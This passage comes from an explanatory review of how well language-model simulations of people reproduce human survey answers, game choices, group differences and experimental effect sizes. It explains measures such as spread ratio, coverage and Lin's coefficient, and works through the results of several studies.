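| Persona simulation | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Survey simulation | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Interview simulation | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Combined simulation | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
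| Sample average for everyone | 0.28 | – | – |
| Random choices | 0.39 | – | – |
| Participants two weeks later | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

No prompted simulation clearly improves on predicting the sample average, and the two correlations rank the simulations in opposite orders. The correlation within a person mostly measures how well a simulation identifies the games in which people hand over larger amounts, and the demographic simulation does well on it. The correlation across people measures how well a simulation identifies the more generous participants, and interviews improve it only slightly. No participant said in the interview how they would play, and Park and colleagues found grounds for inferring it in only about one case in twenty.

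In the prisoner's dilemma, real data again show that a simulation can come closer to the overall cooperation rate while matching fewer individuals. Participants cooperated 64% of the time, compared with 70% for the combined simulations and 98% for the demographic ones. Given how weakly each simulation's choices correlate with people's, the combined simulations should match about 57% of individuals and the demographic ones about 63%. This difference in one game is enough to account for nearly all of the combined simulations' higher average MAE.

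Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' choices reduced MAE to 0.24, but the model did this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. It could beat the sample average because the median minimises absolute error. In the prisoner's dilemma, predicting the average of 0.64 for everyone gives an MAE of 0.46, while predicting that everyone cooperates gives 0.36.

Park and colleagues also tested for hyper-rationality, meaning that simulated choices lie closer than people's to the choice that earns the player the most. That choice is to send everything as first player in the trust game, and to give nothing, return nothing, contribute nothing or defect in the other four decisions. Sending is profitable because second players returned 47% of the tripled money on average, and any return above a third exceeds the amount sent. The measure counts how far a simulation's average choice exceeds people's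 in the profitable direction, ignores differences in the other direction, and averages over the five decisions. Participants' own second round scored 0.013. Demographic simulations scored 0.042 and combined simulations 0.043, so richer information did not reduce the distortion.

The averages for each game suggest a narrower interpretation, that much of the measured rationality could come from the simulations choosing amounts near the middle. People contributed 74% of their money to the public good, and the combined simulations contributed 56%. That gap of 0.18, divided by five, accounts for 0.036 of the 0.043. In the trust game, people sent 68% and the simulations sent 52%. Sending less is less profitable, so this difference counts as zero. A model with no information about the person sends and contributes exactly half.

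The fine-tuned model scores almost the same, 0.044, but for a different reason. It contributes 90% to the public good, more than people do, and its whole score comes from sending 90% in the trust game. When Park and colleagues counted gaps in both directions, the combined simulations' distance from people was 42% smaller than the demographic simulations' distance, almost entirely because of the prisoner's dilemma.

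### Cooperation in a network

Games with many players add another level of comparison, because choices spread from neighbour to neighbour. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models in place of the players. About 600 players in a network each play a prisoner's dilemma with all their neighbours at once. Two cooperators earn 7 points each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator earns nothing. Before each new round, players see what their neighbours chose and earned. The prompts named the two moves after colours to make the game harder for the models to recognise.

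Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation. The researchers continued with the one closest to the human results, a version of Meta's Llama 4, so its group-level agreement with people is partly due to that selection. Cooperation among its agents fell over the early rounds and then levelled off, as it did among the human players. The table shows how often individual players cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets. In the lattice, every player has the same number of neighbours, and in the uneven network some have many more than others. "Rewired" means the connections changed every round.

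| Network | People | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.37 (0.17) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| Uneven network | 0.41 (0.16) | 0.31 (0.15) |
| Lattice, rewired | 0.29 (0.21) | 0.24 (0.05) |
| Uneven network, rewired | 0.32 (0.21) | 0.36 (0.09) |

The average cooperation rates of simulated and human players are similar, with gaps of 4 to 9 percentage points. In three of the four cases, however, the simulated players' rates vary much too little. The human groups included both persistent defectors and frequent cooperators, while most simulated players cooperated at about the same rate.

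Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also replaced every player with a biased coin flip, setting the probability of cooperation to the average human rate. In the rewired lattice, the coin flips matched the human distribution of cooperation rates more closely than the language model did, with an earth mover's distance of 0.125 compared with 0.136. They were also closer in the fixed uneven network, at 0.074 compared with 0.091, but there the model's distance equals the difference between its average cooperation rate and the human average. The coin flips avoid that difference because they use the human average. In the rewired uneven network, the language model was closer.

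The sharpest test was conditional cooperation, which is how likely players are to cooperate given their own last move and the share of neighbours who cooperated. For people, this probability changes roughly linearly with that share. In the fixed lattice, the agents' probability of cooperating typically differed from people's by 0.40 after a player had cooperated and by 0.24 after a defection. After a defection, the agents' slope was also opposite in sign to people's. The agents reached a similar level of cooperation but responded to their neighbours differently, so they would be a poor guide to what happens if the payoffs or the network change.

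In the fixed uneven network, replacing a fifth of the agents with players who choose at random raised the correlation between the simulated and human cooperation curves from 0.62 to 0.74. Random players don't respond to their neighbours, so a closer match between group curves is weak evidence that individual agents decide as people do.

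## Spread, correlations and subgroups

The simulated players in the network experiment cooperated about as often as people on average, but they differed too little from one another. Researchers usually measure this with the ratio of standard deviations:

spread ratio = standard deviation of simulated answers / standard deviation of people's answers

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average. In the ten-person example it is 1.25 for the people and 0.64 for the twins, so the ratio is 0.51 and the twins' answers are about half as spread out as the people's. A ratio below 1 means variance compression. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove a good match, because a simulation that turned every 1 into a 5, every 2 into a 4 and so on would also have a ratio of exactly 1.

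Some compression is unavoidable when a simulation gives its best guess about each person, because the guess leaves out the part of an answer that nobody could predict. The guesses with the smallest squared error have a spread ratio equal to their correlation with people's answers. For the twins, that ratio would be 0.80, well above their actual 0.51.

On the General Social Survey, the decision trees that Park and colleagues trained have a spread ratio of 0.85, although they use no language model. Simulations that use interviews, survey answers or both have similar ratios, from 0.83 to 0.87. The demographic simulation's ratio is lower, at 0.70, but a model fine-tuned with the same five demographic facts only reaches 0.71. Much of the compression may therefore come from guessing with little information. On personality questions, where demographics are even less informative, the demographic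 simulation's ratio falls to 0.42.

A researcher who needs a realistic population can draw answers at random from the model's probabilities, or ask the model for a distribution of answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that asking for a distribution reproduced a group's answers much better than asking for single answers.

The problem was already known from older models. According to *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues found in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) that simulated averages could look close to real ones while the variances and the relationships among answers differed. Wu, Peng and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2026). Fewer than half assessed variance, and most of those that did found less variance than in people.

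Compression matters most when simulated people influence each other. Wu and colleagues mention the threshold models of the sociologist Mark Granovetter, in which each person joins a riot once enough others have joined. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person starts alone, the second follows, and eventually everyone joins. If a simulation keeps the same average threshold but halves the spread, the lowest threshold is about 25, so no riot starts.

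Some purposes may only require knowing which questions divide people most. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested this on 22 questions, with predictions made in advance. The simulated and real rankings of the questions correlated at 0.71 by average answer but only 0.31 by variance, and the latter was not statistically significant. Fine-tuning on an earlier wave of the survey recovered the variance ranking, though the simulated respondents still agreed with each other too much.

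### How answers hang together

Suppose 50 of 100 people support stricter gun laws and 50 support higher welfare spending. Thirty support both, 30 support neither and 40 support only one. In a simulation of these people, 45 support both, 45 support neither and 10 support only one. The shares and standard deviations for each question are identical, so comparing them one question at a time gives a perfect score. But the correlation between the two opinions is 0.2 among the people and 0.8 in the simulation. A campaign that used the simulation to estimate how many of these people support only one of the policies would get 10 instead of 40.

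The average correlation between items extends this to a whole questionnaire. Researchers calculate the correlation for every pair of questions, then average the sizes and ignore the signs, so that positive and negative correlations don't cancel out. Park and colleagues did this for 72 survey questions with ordered options, which make 2,556 pairs.

A related measure uses the first principal component, the weighted sum of the answers that captures as much of their variation as possible. In a political survey it often resembles a left–right scale. Its share of the variance is

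share = largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix / number of questions

For two questions, this share is (1 + |r|) / 2, which is 0.6 for the people in the gun and welfare example and 0.9 for the simulation. For 72 unrelated questions, it would be little more than 1/72, or about 1.4%. A high share means one number about a person largely predicts all their answers.

The third measure is the average correlation between people's attitudes and their political ideology, again ignoring signs. The table shows Park and colleagues' results for all three measures, along with spread and two measures of error on individual questions.

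| Measure | Demographic simulation | Persona simulation | Combined simulation | Fine-tuned model, interviews and surveys | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers (in people's standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Earth mover's distance (steps) | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Spread ratio | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Average correlation between items | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
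| Share of variance on first component | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Ideology predicts attitudes much more strongly in the demographic simulations than in people. The correlation is 0.57 in the simulations and 0.26 in people, which means ideology accounts for about a third of the variance in an attitude in the simulations and about 7% in people. This is not very surprising, since ideology and party are two of the five facts in the prompt. Interviews and survey answers give the model other information to base its answers on.

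Part of the remaining excess in correlation strength comes from random error in people's answers, which weakens the human correlations. The interview simulation's item correlations are 2.0 times as strong as people's, but only 1.4 times after correcting for noise in both the simulated and human answers. The decision trees' correlations are also stronger than people's, by a factor of 1.45. Any method that predicts each person's most likely answer will probably make opinions seem more strongly correlated than they are.

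### When noise looks like realism

Judged by the last three rows of the table, the persona simulation is closer to people than the combined simulation. Yet it has the lowest accuracy of the five simulation types, the narrowest spread and the worst match to the distributions. Park and colleagues attribute its weak correlations to noise. If two thirds of the variance in every answer were random, a true correlation of 0.36 would shrink to

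0.36 × √(1/3 × 1/3) = 0.12

which happens to be the human value. A simulation can therefore get the right average correlation by adding errors to opinions that are much too orderly. The persona simulation's political answers do seem to have little to do with the participants' own. Its average kappa on political attitudes is 0.07, compared with 0.41 for the combined simulation.

Another useful check is whether the same pairs of questions correlate in both datasets. Park and colleagues correlated the simulated item correlations with the human ones across all pairs and got 0.93 for the combined simulation, 0.80 for the persona simulation and 0.77 for the demographic one. They also compared the full two-way tables of answers for each pair, after adjusting each table to match people's distributions on the two single questions. The average total variation distance was 0.10 for the combined simulation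 and 0.22 for the persona simulation, compared with 0.03 for people's retest. The combined simulation is clearly better on both checks, and the average correlation alone would not have shown this.

Correlations also leave out the questions with the most extreme compression. The demographic simulation gave everybody the same answer to three of the 72 questions, including the one about happiness. Correlations are undefined for the 210 pairs of questions that include at least one of these three, so the simulation's average excludes them.

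Training affects distributions and correlations differently, and the effects vary between studies. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) used the World Values Survey to compare persona prompts with a model fine-tuned on demographic groups. The fine-tuned model reproduced the distributions of single questions more closely, and persona prompting was marginally better at the correlations, though neither matched the human pattern. In Park and colleagues' study, fine-tuning with demographics barely changed the single-question measures but lowered the average item correlation from 0.36 to 0.21.

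### Share of the gap closed

Park and colleagues report the same kind of gain for these measures, with the demographic simulation as the baseline and people as the target. For the combined simulation's spread, the share of the gap closed is

(0.87 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.57

On the six measures in the table, the combined simulation closes 49% to 64% of the gap, and the fine-tuned model closes 62% to 77%.

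As before, the result depends on the baseline. In the older GPT-4o version of the study, the demographic simulation already had a spread ratio of 0.94, and the combined simulation had 0.91. The share of the gap closed would be (0.91 − 0.94) / (1 − 0.94) = −0.5, which looks like a failure. Yet 0.91 is closer to the human spread than the 0.87 that counts as a 57% improvement with Claude Opus 5.5. Readers comparing two models need the underlying values as well as the percentages.

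### Coverage

A simulated population can have a reasonable overall spread and still contain nobody who resembles some of the real people. Coverage is the share of real people who have a simulated person nearby. To calculate it, researchers treat each person's answers as a point and draw a circle around each real person that reaches to the *k*-th nearest other real person. A real person is covered if at least one simulated person falls inside their circle.

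In the ten-person example with *k* = 1, coverage is 80%. The two people who answered 5 are not covered, because they are each other's nearest neighbours, so their circles have a radius of zero, and no twin answered 5. Person 1, the only one to answer 1, is covered because the nearest other person is one step away and one twin answered 2. Coverage rises to 100% with *k* = 2, so a paper has to state its *k*. If a simulated sample were the same size as the real one and came from the same population, its expected coverage would be about 1 − 1/2^*k*, which is 50% for *k* = 1 and 97% for *k* = 5.

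*The Persona Fidelity Gap* (2026) found coverage of just 4.6% to 9.4%. It placed about 268,000 Amazon reviewers in a space of product preferences, along with users that a language model simulated from real purchase histories. Basing the simulated users on these histories instead of freely invented personas reduced one measure of distance between the real and simulated populations about thirtyfold. The simulated users also ranked individual items fairly well, with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85. But within a group, they had nearly identical preferences. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of preferences point in the same direction, was 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matching real users.

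Coverage counts a neighbourhood as filled whether it contains one simulated person or a thousand, so it can also be too high. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, show that points along a single winding line can fall in enough neighbourhoods to reach a coverage of 0.89. They add local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how many independent directions the answers vary in around each point. They had eight models fill in a personality questionnaire as 1,144 invented personas with 26 attributes each, and compared the answers with those of 2,058 people from Twin-2K-500.

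| | Coverage | Local intrinsic dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 |

Qwen3-4B's answers come close to those of most real people but vary in only about half as many directions. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, chose the middle option 84% of the time. Without the coverage measure, MiniMax-M2-Her would look the most diverse, but almost no real person has a close match among its answers. Most of these models are small, and part of the mismatch may come from the invented personas, which were deliberately more unusual than a survey sample.

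Xiao and colleagues also conclude that the models that follow their personas most faithfully produce the most polarised populations. In those models, personas with a "high" trait differed from those with a "low" trait by 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations on average. The paper compares this with typical differences between groups of people, which are below 0.5, but that comparison is too harsh because the personas had been told to be high or low on the trait. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4 times the standard deviation within each third. By that standard, the models exaggerate the difference by a factor of two or three.

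Adding detail to a prompt can make simulated people more varied or less. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that richer persona descriptions reduced diversity, while Park and colleagues' interviews and surveys increased it. The kind of detail may explain the difference. Participants' survey answers are directly relevant to the questions that follow, whereas an elaborate customer profile may mostly add traits that usually go together. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues' persona paragraphs produced less spread than five demographic facts did.

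### Differences between groups

Surveys often have to show how groups differ, so a natural baseline for a simulation is to assume no differences. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models on questions from ten high-quality surveys of Americans and Canadians, with groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer.

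The models were also less accurate for disadvantaged groups, such as people with less education or no work. They compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions, they removed real differences in access to services. Because the errors run in both directions, no single correction, such as shrinking all group differences by a third, would fix them.

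The survey average is a demanding baseline because it uses real answers to the same question, which the models did not have. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another agree with a statement. Predicting the average of 50% for both groups is wrong by 5 points for each. A model that predicts 60% and 70% is wrong by 15 points for each, but it gets the 10-point difference between them right. A model can therefore be less accurate than the average and still predict how groups differ.

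*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) shows how to use a known overall result to estimate the results for subgroups. It expresses the accuracy of a prediction as the number of real people from the group who would give an equally good estimate. On 113 poll questions split by party, using the overall result as the estimate for each party group was worth 11 people, which corresponds to a typical error of about 15 percentage points for a share near 50%. GPT and Claude models that answered for the group directly were worth 8 to 35 people. Adding the simulated difference between the group and everyone to the real overall result gave estimates worth 16 to 99 people. Including the overall result in the prompt raised this to between 24 and 128.

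A weaker test checks only whether a simulation reproduces the direction of group differences, for example that Republicans agree more often than Democrats. *Necessary for What?* (2026) points out that a model can pass by answering from the group label alone. If 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats agree with a statement, and the groups are equally large, party explains 4% of the variance in answers. If every simulated Republican agrees and every simulated Democrat disagrees, the direction is right, but party explains 100% of the variance. Comparing the variance explained by party in the real and simulated answers would reveal this stereotyping.

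### Accuracy gaps

Researchers can also compare how accurately a simulation predicts individuals in different groups. Park and colleagues report the gap, in percentage points, between the most and least accurately predicted groups on the General Social Survey.

| Groups by | Demographic simulation | Combined simulation | Participants' retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
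| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The retest column matters because some groups answer less consistently than others. The combined simulation's accuracy gap between ideological groups is the same size as the gap in those groups' own consistency. The simulation was least accurate for moderates, people who hadn't finished high school and those with household incomes under $10,000, and these groups also changed their answers most within two weeks. The simulation may therefore add little unfairness of its own on this measure, although the errors could still differ between groups even where the gaps are equal.

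A small gap is not necessarily a good sign, because random guessing would be about equally bad for everyone and have almost no gap. Chance can also inflate the gap, especially when groups are small, just as it inflates distances between distributions. Only about 24 of the 1,052 participants had not finished high school, so the education figures are quite uncertain.

The groups that are hardest to simulate vary from study to study. Smith reported that Pew's twins did especially badly for Republicans and Black adults, while Park and colleagues found no large gaps by race. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, compared two open-weight models with more than 70,000 answers from the American part of the World Values Survey. Persona prompts did not clearly improve accuracy overall. Accuracy hardly changed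 for most questions but fell sharply for a few questions and some underrepresented groups, and an overall average would barely show these drops. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) therefore recommends separate subgroup checks for each model, question and population.

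## Reproducing the results of experiments

A researcher running an experiment cares less about people's answers than about how much a treatment changes them. To compare treatment effects measured on different scales, researchers divide the difference in average answers between the treatment group and the untreated control group by the standard deviation of the answers. This gives an effect size called Cohen's d:

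d = (average of treatment group − average of control group) / standard deviation

Suppose a message raises agreement by 0.25 scale steps. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, as in the ten-person example, d is 0.2. The twins in that example had a standard deviation of 0.64, so if the message moved their answers by the same 0.25 steps, d would be 0.39. Variance compression can therefore nearly double an effect size even when the simulation gets the raw difference right.

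Researchers compare simulated and human experiments in four main ways. The most lenient is to check whether the effects have the same direction. A coin flip would be right half the time, but a fairer baseline is to predict that every treatment works as its designers hoped, because most published experiments support their hypotheses. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* shows that a match in direction can leave out other differences. It used models to simulate each participant in a survey experiment, rating the accuracy of information from 0 to 10, and applied the same statistical analysis to the human and simulated answers. The models reproduced the direction of several human effects, but the size of the effects varied by model, as did the differences between people who responded strongly and those who responded weakly.

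Another comparison is whether the effect is statistically significant in both experiments or in neither. Significance depends on both the sample size and the effect. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is not significant with 100 people per group (p = 0.16), but it is highly significant with 1,000. Simulated participants are easy to generate, so a simulation with exactly the right effect can produce a significant result where the original experiment did not, because the researcher used a larger sample.

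The remaining comparisons concern the size of each effect and how the effects rank across experiments. Someone choosing which of ten messages to test on people mainly needs the ranking, but deciding whether a message is worth its cost requires the size of its effect.

### Correlation and Lin's coefficient

Many studies report the correlation between simulated and human effects, which mostly measures whether the simulation puts the effects in the right order. Suppose three experiments have human effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a simulation gives 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The correlation is 1, although every simulated effect is five times the human effect. The mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.8, four times the error from predicting zero effect for every treatment.

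Lin's concordance coefficient measures order and size together:

concordance = 2 × covariance / [variance of human effects + variance of simulated effects + (difference between their averages)²]

The covariance is the average product of the two sets' deviations from their own averages. Here it is 0.033, the variances are 0.007 and 0.167, and the averages differ by 0.8, so Lin's coefficient is 0.067 / (0.007 + 0.167 + 0.64) = 0.08. It equals the ordinary correlation multiplied by a factor that is 1 when the averages and spreads match and smaller when they don't. In this example, the coefficient is below 1 entirely because of that factor.

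The table adds some other predictions for the same three experiments.

| Predicted effects | Correlation | MAE | Lin's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | −1 | 0.13 | −1 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | undefined | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | undefined | 0.20 | 0 |

A prediction that puts the effects in exactly the reverse order has a much lower MAE than the inflated simulation, and predicting the same effect for every experiment gives the lowest MAE. Lin's coefficient avoids both problems, but a low value doesn't show what went wrong, so a paper should report the correlation next to it. Knowing the cause is useful because inflation can be corrected. Here, dividing the first row by five makes it exact. A researcher could estimate the divisor from past experiments if it stays about the same for new ones.

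### Seventy survey experiments

The best-known positive result comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to simulate 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative American samples. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical respondent, the experimental material and the survey question, then inferred each treatment effect by comparing simulated answers across conditions. The simulated and human results correlated at 0.85 over 476 effects. The correlation was 0.90 for studies not yet published, which the model could hardly have memorised.

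*Nature* published the work as *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), now with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation was still strong, including with well-known open-weight models. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people predicting the same results. But it consistently overestimated effect sizes, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the findings. Bickley also notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

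A simulation's results can correlate highly with real results across many experiments and still be of little use for choosing between treatments, because the correlation may only reflect differences between experiments. Suppose one experiment tests three messages with effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and another tests three with effects of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. If a simulation gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the first experiment and 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 for the second, it ranks the messages backwards in both, but the correlation over all six is 0.90 because it correctly gives the second experiment larger effects.

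Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once, with 606 effects in total. Comparing many treatments is closer to the choice that a campaign or health agency faces. The correlations were lower for the megastudies but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts, so the task seems to be hard for people too.

Other collections of experiments have given weaker results. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4 rerun about 150 scenario-based experiments from psychology and management. Hullman and colleagues report a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the human and simulated effects, with the simulated effects again too large. *The AI interviewer*, a study of automated interviewing that summarises the same work, reports that GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.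 For example, an apology might calm customers only if the company was at fault. A simulation that gets the average effect of apologies right can easily miss this difference.

### Five experiments on 1,052 people

The simulations of the 70 experiments used GPT-4, which is now an old model, and gave it only short descriptions of the respondents. The study by Park and colleagues shows what changes with a much newer model and richer information. Besides the survey and the games, its participants took part in five published experiments, on subjects such as whether people judge a harm to be worse when it was intended, and whether having power makes people less trusting. The researchers chose the five from a large replication project, selecting experiments in which 1,000 participants would be enough to detect the effect. They then ran the same five experiments on the simulations.

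| Simulation | Median inflation of effect size | Effect in the experiment with a near-zero human result (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 8.2 | 0.23, significant |
| Persona | 5.8 | 0.16, significant |
| Survey | 5.5 | −0.16, significant |
| Interview | 5.2 | not significant |
| Combined | 4.9 | not significant |
| Participants | 1 | 0.04, not significant |

The effects in the combined simulations correlated with the human effects at 0.92, but they were about five times too large in the median experiment. Adding interviews and survey answers brought this inflation down from 8.2, which closes 46% of the distance to the human value of 1. Park and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to more realistic variance. However, too little variation in the simulated answers is unlikely to explain all of the inflation. The demographic simulations had a spread ratio of 0.70 on the General Social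 Survey, which would inflate an effect size by a factor of only 1.4. Unless their answers in the experiments were far more uniform, the simulated participants must also have reacted too strongly to the treatments.

The last column concerns an experiment on whether dehumanising people makes others more willing to harm them. The participants showed almost no effect. Three kinds of simulation showed a significant one, and in the survey simulations it was in the opposite direction from the other two. Comparing only whether the effects are significant exaggerates some of the disagreement. With about 1,050 participants, an estimate of d has a standard error of roughly 0.06. If the simulated experiment is equally noisy, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09. The difference between the persona simulations' effect of 0.16 and the human 0.04 could therefore be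 due to chance, although only the first is significant. The demographic and survey results differ from the human one by more than twice that standard error, so those disagreements are probably real.

Five experiments are too few to conclude much about ordering. If they were a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.92 would run from about 0.20 to 0.99. One experiment with a much larger effect than the rest can also produce a high correlation almost by itself. And because the researchers looked for effects that a sample of 1,000 could detect, the results provide little evidence about small effects, which are common in social science and which a simulation that exaggerates effects is most likely to get wrong. There is better evidence that simulations inflate effects, since this happens in every type of simulation and in the earlier studies, but the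 amount of inflation clearly varies. Dividing the simulated effects by two, a correction learned from the 70 experiments, would have left most of the inflation in place here.

Inflation is a serious problem for one of the most natural uses of a simulation, which is deciding how many people to recruit. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a two-group experiment needs approximately

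people per group = 15.7 / d²

If the true effect is 0.2, an experiment needs about 390 people per group. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so if a simulation overstates the effect by a factor of two, a quarter of that number will look sufficient.

| Inflation of a true effect of 0.2 | Planned people per group | Actual chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|
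| None | 390 | 80% |
| 2 times | 98 | 29% |
| 4.9 times | 17 | 9% |

A researcher who trusted the last row would very likely find nothing and might abandon a treatment that works.

### HumanStudy-Bench

Most of these studies used their own comparison and set of experiments, which makes the results hard to combine. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) provides a common platform that reruns published experiments and applies the original statistical tests to the simulated data.

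The researchers screened about 100 candidate papers with help from a language model and kept studies with full documentation, clear statistical tests and no special equipment. For each of the 12 they selected, they extracted the instructions, conditions, questions, tests and human results into a standard format, and people checked the extracted material. The platform then presents the tasks to simulated participants one trial at a time, runs each study's own analysis on their answers and scores the outcome against the human result. Each simulation uses the same number of participants as the original study, so nobody can make a result statistically significant by simulating more people.

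The 12 studies are classics of psychology and economics. They include studies of the trust game and of the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. Liu and colleagues ran them with ten models and four kinds of prompt: no identity, an instruction to act as a human participant, demographics, and demographics with an invented life story.

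Asking a model what an experiment found is much less work than simulating every participant. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used this simpler method to predict the conclusions of 276 field experiments, and about 78% of the predictions were right. Such predictions may be useful, but they provide no evidence that simulated participants behave like people. A model could correctly predict that people fall for the framing effect and still answer every framing question consistently when playing a participant.

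#### Agreement on whether an effect exists

The Probability Alignment Score measures whether human and simulated data support the same conclusion. It replaces the yes-or-no verdict on significance with a probability, so that p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 count as nearly the same evidence. For each test, the platform calculates how many times more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. If this ratio is Λ, and both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability of an effect is

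π = Λ / (1 + Λ)

The score is the probability that people and simulation agree, either because both have the effect or because neither does:

score = π(people) × π(simulation) + [1 − π(people)] × [1 − π(simulation)]

The paper works through an example with the false consensus effect, people's tendency to think their own choice is more common than others think it is. In the original study, 320 students read a story, said what they would do and estimated how many of their peers would do the same. The evidence for the effect was overwhelming (Λ was around 100 million), so π is practically 1 for people. Suppose a simulation finds no significant effect and its Λ is 0.15. Then its π is 0.15 / 1.15 = 0.13, and the score is 1 × 0.13 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.13. Liu and colleagues print about 0.20, which doesn't follow from their formula, but either score indicates strong disagreement between the simulation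 and people.

If the human evidence is evenly balanced, π is 0.5 for people and the score is 0.5 whatever the simulation does. This is reasonable, since an ambiguous human result can't show whether a simulation is right. But the formula would give a strong effect in the wrong direction a score close to 1, so the platform uses a version with three possibilities (a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect), under which a reversed effect scores near zero.

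When several tests belong to one finding, the platform averages their log-odds, which gives extreme scores extra weight. For example, tests that score 0.99 and 0.50 combine to 0.91, instead of the plain average of 0.75. The platform then combines the findings within each study the same way and takes a plain average over the 12 studies.

#### Agreement on size

The Effect Consistency Score is Lin's coefficient, calculated from the human and simulated effect sizes. Human results contain chance errors, so even a perfect simulation would not reach 1. Liu and colleagues estimated that a replication matching the true human effects would score about 0.93.

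The two scores pick different winners.

| Model and prompt | Probability Alignment Score | Effect Consistency Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, demographics | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, told to act as a participant | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 Nano, no identity | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Gemini 3 Flash with demographics had the best alignment. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best consistency, but its score was only 29% of what a perfect replication would get. Alignment averaged 0.40 over all single models and prompts. Individual tests mostly scored near 0 or near 1, so the simulations reproduced some effects and missed others almost entirely. Adding demographics improved alignment for nine of the ten models compared with no identity, but the invented life stories did not reliably improve it further.

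Lin's coefficient is the product of a correlation and a factor for scale, so Liu and colleagues could examine the two separately. No simulation had a correlation above 0.31 with the human effects, while the factor for scale was often close to 1. They conclude that the simulations have roughly the right scale but the wrong pattern. Park and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with the effects in good order but far off in scale.

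Several differences could explain this. The human effects in *HumanStudy-Bench* are all strong, while those in the five experiments ranged from 0.04 to 0.90, and a narrower range of effects lowers a correlation. The benchmark also mixes very different tasks, from guessing games to judgments of personality, and most of its ten models are small or inexpensive, so the strongest current models might do better. The finding about scale also describes the effects as a group. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the regression line predicting simulated effects from human ones has a slope of 0.53, which the paper describes as dampening. But because the correlation is only 0.31, the simulated effects must be about 1.7 times as spread out as the human ones, with some far too large and others far too small.

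Choosing only strong, well-replicated effects gives the benchmark reliable human results, but the alignment score then hardly tests for false positives. A simulation that produced an enormous effect in the expected direction every time would score close to 1, yet it would fail on cases like the near-zero result in the five experiments.

### Better answers, worse effects

Human results exist for all of the experiments above, but researchers usually want to simulate an experiment that nobody has run. They could check the simulation against ordinary survey answers instead, but this assumes that accurate answers lead to accurate effects. Li and Ji (2026) tested this assumption in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The experiment compared the effects of 11 interventions on belief in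 climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action, which was measured with a task. Three models answered for each participant.

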